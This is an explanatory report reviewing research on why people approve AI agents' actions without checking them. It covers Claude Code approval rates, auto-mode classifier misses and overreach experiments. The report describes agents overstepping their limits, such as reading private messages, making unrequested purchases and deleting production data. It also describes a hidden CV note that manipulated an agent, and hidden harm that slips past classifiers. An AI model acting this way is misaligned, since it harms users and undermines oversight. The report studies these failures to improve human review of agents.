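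People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people who could select two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and had understood the situation less well. The other three groups did not clearly differ from one another, so having a choice at all seems to matter much more than the number of options.

These people felt less responsible, but they did not clearly hold the developer or the AI system more responsible. Participants rated the developer about equally responsible in every group. Faas and colleagues report the same for the AI system, although one of their tests found a difference between the groups with one and six options.

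The group with one option also decided fastest and most accurately, but its accuracy came from the design of the experiment, so it doesn't support yes-or-no approval. In the first nine videos, the simulated AI never removed the correct action, so when it left only one action, that action was always right. This group rejected the offer in only 22 of about 700 decisions. If the AI had sometimes left a dangerous action as the only option, the same readiness to accept would have caused crashes.

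Their lower sense of responsibility may also have been reasonable. Rejecting every action could not rescue the drone, so a person with one option had very little power over what happened to it. Faas and colleagues call this a "pseudo-choice". The engineer had more power, because clicking "no" would have saved the customer's order. If people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice, as Faas and colleagues argue, the engineer should feel more responsible than the drone overseers did. But this depends on whether refusal seems like a real alternative at the time. An engineer who wants the database tidied by the end of the day may think that clicking "no" means not getting the work done.

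The timing of the ratings also complicates the comparison. By the final crash, the people with several options had made more mistakes of their own. Those with one option had seen the AI give reliable advice, so when its last recommendation failed, they had good reason to think the failure wasn't theirs. Ratings after each video would have shown whether the people with one option felt less responsible from the start.

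### When the teammate is an AI system instead of a colleague

None of this shows that people feel less responsible with a machine than with another person, which would require comparing the two. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that made this comparison. In total, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but the story did not say which teammate had caused it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two, with higher numbers meaning more for the employee.

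In some versions the participant imagined being the employee. In others they judged somebody else.

| Whose responsibility, and for what | With a human colleague | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Own, discrimination (study 1) | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Own, irresponsible lending (study 3) | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Own, discrimination (study 4) | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Another employee's, discrimination (study 4) | 55.1 | 64.1 |
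| Another employee's, filing error (study 2) | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Another employee's, falsified finances (study 2) | 51.4 | 64.6 or 65.6 |

The paper gives two figures for the last result, so the increase there was either 13 or 14 points. The smallest increase was 7 points, in study 1. The person's share rose in every comparison, whether the mistake was serious or minor and whether participants judged themselves or someone else.

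People still assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned others. In study 4, participants gave an employee who worked with an AI system 64 points, but gave themselves 56 in the same position. In study 1, the share participants gave themselves stayed just under half. Answers in that study also varied more when the partner was an AI system, which suggests that people disagreed about how responsible a machine can be.

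Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the increase to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each teammate seems to make its own choices. An AI system works within limits that other people set, so the human looks like the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision. In study 2, observers saw the employee as much more autonomous relative to an AI system than relative to a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for about 5 points of the average 12-point rise in the employee's share.

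That leaves more than half of the increase unexplained. The researchers tested two other explanations, that AI threatens people's sense of self-worth and that people see less of a mind in it, and neither accounted for the result. They measured how autonomous each party seemed but did not vary it separately, so they haven't shown that giving the AI more freedom would reduce the human's share. They also measured perceived autonomy only among observers, and people who take responsibility themselves may do so for another reason, such as thinking it would sound absurd to blame the software.

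A more basic problem is that the slider measures a person's share of responsibility, not its amount. Suppose someone would rate their own responsibility at 4 out of 10 and a colleague's at 6, which gives them a 40% share. With an AI system in the colleague's place, they might rate themselves at 3 and the system at 2, because they doubt that software can be responsible for much. Their share rises to 60% although they feel less responsible. The results of Nyilasy and colleagues are as consistent with this possibility as with a real increase in felt responsibility.

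Participants also only imagined the mistake, so accepting blame didn't put their jobs or reputations at risk. Experiments in which people actually worked with a partner give less support to the idea that machines make people feel more responsible. The players in Ciardo's third experiment reported a similar loss of control with the robot and the human, although only 26 people remained in that analysis. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites earlier research that also found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between all-human teams and human-AI teams.

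### When people can hand the decision over

Some people also use a machine to avoid responsibility for real decisions. Hüholt and Szech asked people to choose between two donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. The choice was hypothetical for some participants, while for others the researchers paid out one donation in ten. Everyone could decide themselves or delegate, either to an AI system or to another participant. In the larger of two studies, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI system, compared with 18.3% when it was a person.

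How responsible people felt depended much more on whether they delegated the decision than on whether the delegate was a human or an AI system. People who delegated rated their own responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale than people who decided for themselves. The gap was 0.24 of a point wider with an AI delegate, mostly because people who kept the decision felt slightly more responsible (by 0.16 of a point) when the alternative was an AI system. Among those who delegated, estimated responsibility was only about 0.08 of a point lower with an AI system than with a human.

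It is also unclear whether delegating made participants feel less responsible. They chose whether to delegate, so those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to do it.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), each participant divided $10 between themselves and a stranger and could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by telling the stranger a payment code. About 35% of participants involved ChatGPT, even though this made the experiment much longer. Compared with the other participants, they gave the stranger significantly less and tended to hold ChatGPT more responsible for the transfer. In a control condition, the researchers replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program to separate the effect of seeing the AI as responsible from the effect of having any software in between.

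Tontrup and Sprigman found that generous people were more likely than selfish people to involve ChatGPT. Their explanation is that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and therefore gain more from sharing the responsibility. The link with responsibility is still a correlation, and people may have decided that the AI was responsible to justify what they wanted to do.

Hüholt and Szech found signs of this kind of reasoning. People who could delegate to an AI rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when their decision had real consequences and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. When the delegate was human, ratings of AI did not differ between real and hypothetical decisions. The effect is small, but it suggests that people think a little better of a machine when that would relieve them of a burden. An engineer who doesn't want to look up a database address has a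 similar motive to believe that the agent already checked it.

People may also feel less responsible for what a machine does when they give it less explicit instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which people could earn more by lying about a die roll. When they reported the result themselves, 95% were honest. That fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, to roughly half when they chose its training data, and to fewer than 16% when they only had to set it a goal. These results fit Didion's finding that people more readily disown what a computer does when they have not specified it, though the experiments measured lying rather than feelings of responsibility.

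Delegation does not always make people more selfish. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, from the German research centre RC Trust, reports early results in which people who delegated to an AI system made more generous choices in a game of dividing money but cooperated less in three other games. They were also more likely to delegate again when delegating had earned them more. Some people who delegate may therefore be thinking more about profit than guilt.

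Unlike the people in all of these cases, who delegate the decision, an approver formally keeps it. Approval comes closest to delegation when the approver has stopped reading the prompts and treats the agent's proposal as the decision.

### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing answers to different questions.

| Experiment | What it compared | What the person did | What they rated |
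|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon or circle | Being alone or with a machine that could act | Stopped it themselves | Their control |
| Moving character | Choosing a direction or leaving it to the computer | Gave an instruction | Whether they caused the movement |
| Drone | Several options or one | Chose or accepted an action | Their responsibility |
| Loan team | An AI or a human teammate | Imagined or read about a mistake | The human's share |
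| Donation | An AI or a human delegate | Kept the decision or gave it away | Their responsibility |

The engineer's experience could fit most of these results at once. They might feel less in control than if they had written the command alone, because the agent also had a part in it. They might feel even less responsible if "approve" seemed the only practical answer. But they might accept more of the blame than if a colleague had proposed the same command, because many people think a colleague can be at fault in a way that software cannot.

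The two sides make different predictions about how approving an agent's proposal compares with approving a colleague's. The loan studies predict that the approver will claim a larger share of the responsibility with the agent. The balloon game suggests that the approver's sense of control will be about the same. If both are right, an approver might take more of the blame afterwards without having felt more in control when they clicked, which is when a feeling of responsibility could still lead them to check the address.

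### What this means for someone clicking "approve"

Approvers probably feel somewhat less in control than if they had done the work alone. Two teams found this with a robot and with an emoji, even though the machine did nothing in the rounds that counted. Whether approvers also feel less responsible is less certain. The strongest evidence that they do comes from the drone overseers, who had a worse reason to say no than the engineer had. These experiments also don't establish that a machine reduces felt responsibility more than a human colleague would.

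Even a reliable change in how responsible people feel might not change what they do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research in which users of self-driving vehicles generally said they accepted responsibility. However, the strength of their sense of agency did not predict whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong. Caspar's commanders, by contrast, ordered fewer shocks when they felt more responsible. The two results come from different tasks, and neither shows whether an approver who feels more responsible will read a command more carefully.

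None of the experiments described here used approval prompts from a working agent, and Nyilasy and colleagues list "approval required" policies among the conditions to test next. A direct test is worth looking for before basing policy on experiments with balloons and drones. It would randomly assign people who use agents at work to write a command themselves, approve one from a colleague or approve one from an agent. Some commands would be harmful, and refusing them would prevent the harm. Participants would rate their own responsibility and the other party's on separate scales, both before and after learning the outcome. The researchers would also record which participants opened the settings file to check the address.

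## How often does an approval prompt stop a harmful action?

In tests published in 2026, people refused between one in seven and three in four harmful actions at an approval prompt, depending on the test. Much of this variation comes from the very different situations the tests put people in. Anthropic has published the most data, but its most quoted figure, the overall approval rate, is the least informative.

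### What an approval rate leaves open

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from the 93% reported in an earlier post. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people are paying attention. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 10 of the requests are harmful. A 97% approval rate means 30 refusals, which could include all of the harmful requests or none of them. If 60 of the requests were harmful, though, 30 refusals could stop at most half of them. In general, the share of harmful requests that people catch can't exceed the refusal rate divided by the share of requests that are harmful. In ordinary coding, probably well under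 3% of requests are harmful, in which case a 97% approval rate would put this limit above 100% and rule nothing out.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, while a request to run the tests leaves little to disagree about. We can't tell from these figures how many of the rejections were about harm.

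A prompt also can't stop an action that never triggers one. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### One dangerous command per tester

Researchers can measure how often people catch harmful actions only if they know which actions are harmful, so Anthropic planted some. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

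Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Testers missed most of the commands even early in a session, so a long run of prompts can't be the main reason they missed them.

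Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which we would need to know to tell whether approval prevents harm or only shifts the blame. The 3% refusal rate among ordinary users is a rough substitute. If the testers were similar to those users, they were over four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a typical one. That would mean the prompt made them somewhat selective, but 86% of them still approved.

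It is uncertain how far the result applies to people at work. The code was not the testers' own and nothing real was at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than the engineer whose company's customers depended on the database. They also knew less about what a command might affect. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and people may catch even fewer commands whose only fault is a wrong address.

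Anthropic was also arguing for the product it tested, since it published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads.

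The 89% also depends on the commands. Anthropic's earlier post reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped during employees' sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

Outside researchers found a larger weakness when the harm lies in code that a command sets off. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes to clear out old build files with the command "make clean && make". In one project, this deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, a project file redefines "clean" so that the command deletes the source code and its history. A person who sees only the command on an approval prompt can't tell which will happen. The researchers tested six existing automated systems, including auto mode,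 on 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way. Depending on the system, between 35.3% and 94.1% of the tasks ended in harm. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so this isn't a direct test of the product Anthropic ships.

### What would a person add to the classifier?

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

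| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the person to allow each command would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone.

This gain is smaller than expected from the testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6%. At that rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught 6, or 5%. The most likely reason is that some commands looked more innocent than others to both the testers and the classifier. A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the testers approved most of the commands that the classifier missed.

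The calculation also assumes that neither check affects the other. The testers did not know that a classifier would judge the same commands. Someone who knows that a classifier has already passed a command may look at it less closely, which would be a textbook case of diffusion of responsibility. Even the six extra catches might then disappear.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 on the ten-point severity scale means harm such as deleting rows from a production database, which is roughly what happened to the medical supply orders.

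Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action at or above that severity level that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also had a higher rate at every other severity level the company tested.

Unlike the testers, these people were doing their own work with real consequences. But users chose which mode to work in, so the groups may have differed before any prompt appeared. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who follow this advice will do their riskiest work in manual mode, so more manual sessions will contain serious harm even if these users review every command well. Assigning the mode at random would avoid this by dividing risky work about equally between the groups.

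The percentages are also harder to interpret because they give the share of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, that involved serious harm. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily over trivial matters, the extra flagged sessions lower auto mode's percentage without preventing any harm. A harmful action in a manual session may also have run under one of the user's standing rules, without anyone seeing a prompt. The comparison is decent evidence that manual approval, as people currently use it, doesn't make sessions especially safe, but weak evidence that switching a given user to auto mode would cut their risk by more than half.

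### Eighteen actions, seven of them uninvited

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages.

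One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. People in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones. They could clearly tell the two apart, as we would expect if approval prevents harm. They spent an average of only 142 seconds in total on all 18 decisions.

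For each overreach action, the table gives the share of prompts that people approved. In the third group, only participants whose rule was "ask" saw a prompt.

| Overreach action | Decided on every action | Model screened first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
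| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Not every approval here is a mistake, because the study counts any action the task did not call for as overreach, and a traveller may be happy for the assistant to phone the airport. Excluding that call, people who decided on every action approved 32% of the overreach. A questionnaire before the task provides stronger evidence of failure. It asked participants what they would want an assistant to do in similar cases. In the group with standing rules, 56 prompts concerned actions that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of the 56.

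People who wrote standing rules, before the agent could make a tempting offer, blocked less overreach than people who decided on every action. The difference was about 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. In total, 148 of the 245 overreach actions in this group went ahead. People approved 133 of these at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

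The approval rate may be high partly because more permissive people saw the prompts. Someone who had ruled out all access to private information never got a prompt about bank transactions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the group let more overreach through even after counting everything its "never" rules blocked. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after random assignment ended. Among participants from the randomised phase, the gap was 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The experiment doesn't show why writing rules went with more approvals. Perhaps people who had just set up a policy felt they had already dealt with the risk.

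In the group with a screening model, the model sent participants all seven overreach actions and three necessary ones for approval. Participants knew the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, but they still approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked these actions instead, none of the overreach would have gone ahead, but the assistant couldn't have booked the airport ride either. Claude Code users face a similar choice when auto mode blocks a command and the agent asks them to approve it anyway. Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked, though they had no warning that anything was wrong.

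Yan's figures also show that an approval rate reveals little about how often people stop overreach. The people who decided on every action approved about 73% of prompts, mainly because so many of the proposals were overreach. If only one proposal in a hundred had been overreach, and they had approved each kind at the same rate as in the study, they would have approved about 94% overall, which is close to Anthropic's original figure. They would still have stopped three in five of the overreach actions.

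### Three more tests

Sometimes people approve a harmful action because the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing on a standard prompt looks wrong.

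In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A different group, which saw the user's original instruction, the relevant history and a statement of what the action would do, approved 24%. That group also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests and took a median of about 33 seconds per decision, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt. Some of what looks like carelessness at a prompt is therefore due to missing information, although the extra information did not prevent all unsafe approvals.

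People notice far less when they are absorbed in a task of their own. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, with help from an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In the CV task, for example, a note hidden in one CV manipulated the agent's ranking. Afterwards, only 8.6% of those who had seen just a general warning at the start said they had noticed, or might have noticed, anything unusual. When an alert interrupted people at the suspicious output, 25% said so. Participants had no approval prompt to refuse, and noticing something odd is easier than stopping it.

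Programmers also missed errors in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers built small functions with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault. The faulty code passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the fault (10.8 minutes against 5.8), so time was a better sign of real checking than confidence.

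### Why the catch rates differ so much

| Test | What people were there to do | How common the harm was | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, general warning only | Finish an assignment with an agent's help | In every task, unannounced | 8.6% noticed |
| Anthropic | Write code, with prompts along the way | One prompt per session | 13.6% refused |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Build functions with an agent | Hidden faults in two of six tasks | 39% fixed |
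| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Judge an agent's requests | Six of 12 requests | 45% refused |
| Yan, every action | Supervise an assistant | Seven of 18 actions | 60% refused |

People caught the most harmful actions when judging the agent was their whole job. Yan told participants to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and they had no other task. Anthropic's testers were there to write code, and they had to answer each prompt before moving to the next step.

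The kind of action matters too. Yan's prompts used everyday language, and anyone can decide whether they want a $25 lounge pass. A shell command is harder to understand, and its effect may depend on files the prompt doesn't show.

The number of prompts probably explains some of the gap between Anthropic's study and Yan's, given the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. But it can't explain most of the gap, because those testers caught so little even early on. In Yan's experiment, the two groups with fewer prompts (10 and about 11, instead of 18) approved a larger share of the overreach they saw.

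The rarity of harmful actions may matter more than the number of prompts. When seven of 18 proposals are out of line, people soon learn that refusing is part of the job, but someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has learned that it isn't. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend that future studies vary how common violations are. None of these five tests varied this. The tests also differed in their participants and in what counted as harm, so we can't say how much each factor contributed to the spread in results.

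The engineer who approved the deletion resembled Anthropic's testers much more than Yan's supervisors. The engineer's job was to get the database tidied, dangerous proposals were rare, and the prompt showed a technical command. The prompt's harmless description also hid the problem, much as the ordinary file name did in the invoice example. The engineer did have good reason to be careful, because the database was the company's own and the customers were real. Until someone tests this by planting harmless copies of dangerous commands in people's everyday work, it seems safer to assume that prompts during coding stop closer to 14% of harmful actions than 60%.

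Developers who review code carefully may still approve agent actions carelessly. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who knew of none.

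## Why do people approve actions they have not checked?

Diffusion of responsibility predicts that people check an agent's action less carefully when the agent, its developer or their employer might also have caught the problem. But people also check less when they are tired or in a hurry, when they have seen the same prompt many times, or when they have learned that checking is rarely worth the effort. We therefore can't tell from an approval alone which explanation is right.

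*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

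The interviewees gave mostly mundane reasons. One said that the requests had started to look alike, "so after that, I stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver something and read nothing. The evidence on time pressure is mostly testimony like this, but it is plausible. In the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the prompts that helped people catch unsafe requests also took twice as long to answer.

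A few interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what it can damage. This comes closest to diffusion of responsibility because they were relying on something else to prevent harm, though relying on a sandbox that works is also sensible. Hardly anyone talked about sharing responsibility, but that doesn't rule out diffusion, since Darley and Latané's participants denied that the other listeners had affected them.

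### No prompt, or one that hides the effect

Some actions go unchecked because the user has turned off approval prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of those, the user had switched to a mode that allows every action without asking.

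In 31 reports, the person did get a prompt, but it showed a command and not its effect on their files, as in the "make clean" example. A few reports fall into both groups. In one case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, and the prompt showed a dense script with an option not to be asked about that editing command in future.

Zhong and colleagues argue that long runs of uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. The reports are consistent with this but can't establish it, because people post about disasters, so the collection doesn't count the times someone read a prompt and refused. The researchers also partly inferred why users had turned the prompts off. Still, the 80 cases are a reason not to explain every unchecked action by what someone was thinking at the moment of approval. These users had decided earlier, perhaps weeks earlier, to turn off prompts in general.

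### Seeing the same box again

Habituation is a weakening response to something that happens repeatedly. On the standard account, the brain stores a model of it, compares each new occurrence with that model, and suppresses the response when they match. This happens without any decision to stop paying attention.

The best evidence comes from *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), which used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a second experiment, people saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their own phones over three weeks. By the end, they heeded the warnings much less.

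Some participants saw warnings that kept changing colour, symbol or movement, and they kept heeding them at a high rate. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that these changes led people to comply 20% more of the time. A new background colour gives no information about the danger and doesn't change who is responsible for the outcome, so neither diffusion of responsibility nor weighing effort against risk can easily explain the improvement.

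Habituation can also be very fast. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a research review, cites a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues describe, only 14% of users immediately noticed that the content of a familiar dialog box had changed. Anthropic's testers faced much the same situation, and 13.6% refused the planted command. The two percentages are close by coincidence, but the similarity of the tasks makes habituation a strong candidate for why so few of the testers refused.

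### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

People also miss things because those things are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

When targets are rare, people might miss more of them because they get worse at telling a target from everything else, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or they might demand more evidence before saying that a target is there, which is a shift in their criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large shift in criterion (1.8 standard deviations) and no reliable change in sensitivity. Small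 studies reported the largest shifts, so the true figure may be lower.

For approvals, this means an engineer who has seen hundreds of harmless commands may still be able to recognise a dangerous one but need a much more obvious sign of danger before rejecting it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to drifting attention instead, based on an experiment with 60 people. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the combined result, because mind wandering should also make people worse at telling targets from non-targets.

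The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Approvers rarely get such clear feedback, though an engineer whose program still works after each approval gets a rough version of it. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of trials. The harmful share of shell commands may be far smaller, and nobody knows how far the results extend to them.

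Adding a second person doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback, which also produced more false alarms.

### Trusting the agent and losing the skill to doubt it

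Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can happen even when people look at the information that would reveal the error. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people working with an automated assistant called up the information that would have exposed its error but still missed it. Afterwards they did not know what the information had been. In another study, most pilots looked at the display that shows the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

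An approver who has read the agent's description, "Remove stale test orders", can make the same mistake when reading the deletion command. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

They also argue that the problem gets worse with time, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent well, a person needs knowledge of the task, a habit of critical judgement and an up-to-date picture of the situation. Doing the work maintains all three. Once an agent does the work, the person gets less practice and loses track of the details, and so relies more on superficial signs such as a fluent explanation. For example, an engineer who has let an agent handle every database connection for a year may no longer recognise the production address on sight.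 In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moment when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which give the next overseer even less reason to stop and think.

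Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a long plan is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are changing. They argue that better explanations and logs help but do not solve the problem, because people must still have the skill to use them and a wrong explanation can mislead.

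The part about skill is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who approved an agent's actions, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. The slogan also merges using an agent with approving its actions. Using an agent probably erodes skill because the person stops practising, and this would happen even if nobody asked them to approve anything. Showing that approving actions erodes skill further would require a study that followed approvers for months.

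### Does sharing a check reduce effort?

None of these mechanisms depends on responsibility. Diffusion of responsibility adds to the explanation only if people check less because someone or something else shares the job. Psychologists call this social loafing, where a person puts less effort into a task in a group than they would alone.

Cymek and colleagues tested whether people inspect less carefully when they believe a robot has already inspected the same items. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. Half of them worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw its red marks around the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects. Students who worked with the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, compared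 with 4.2 for those who worked alone.

Both groups spent about the same time searching, uncovered about the same amount of each image, and said they felt responsible for the task. The researchers suspect that the robot group looked at the images without fully taking in what they showed. If so, measuring how long someone spends on an approval prompt, or asking how responsible they feel, would not reveal the problem.

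However, this is only weak evidence for diffusion. The difference is statistically significant by the usual test only if one assumes beforehand that the robot could not have helped. More importantly, the rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. People working alone found defects throughout, on about a quarter of the images. People in the robot group went through 240 images before the first unmarked defect appeared, so they had good reason to stop expecting one, whoever was responsible for finding it.

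*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) describes a cleaner test, with two humans. Participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. When partners expected feedback only on the team's result, each made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs outperformed individuals.

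The automation was the same in every group, so habituation, rarity and opaque displays can't easily explain the difference. The difference appeared when two people shared the job and disappeared when each expected to answer for their own part, as diffusion of responsibility predicts. The experiment doesn't show whether people treat an AI agent as that kind of partner. People do report slightly less control when a machine could also have acted, but that is a much smaller claim than saying they treat it as a partner.

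Sharing a check doesn't always reduce effort. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had two people search the same simulated mammograms in turn. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort, although both knew someone else was doing the same job. When the marks were visible, second inspectors searched for less time than first inspectors but found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms, so their shorter search may have reflected efficiency rather than laziness. Cymek also cites a proofreading experiment in which second readers spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader had been highly reliable, but not if the first reader had been careless.

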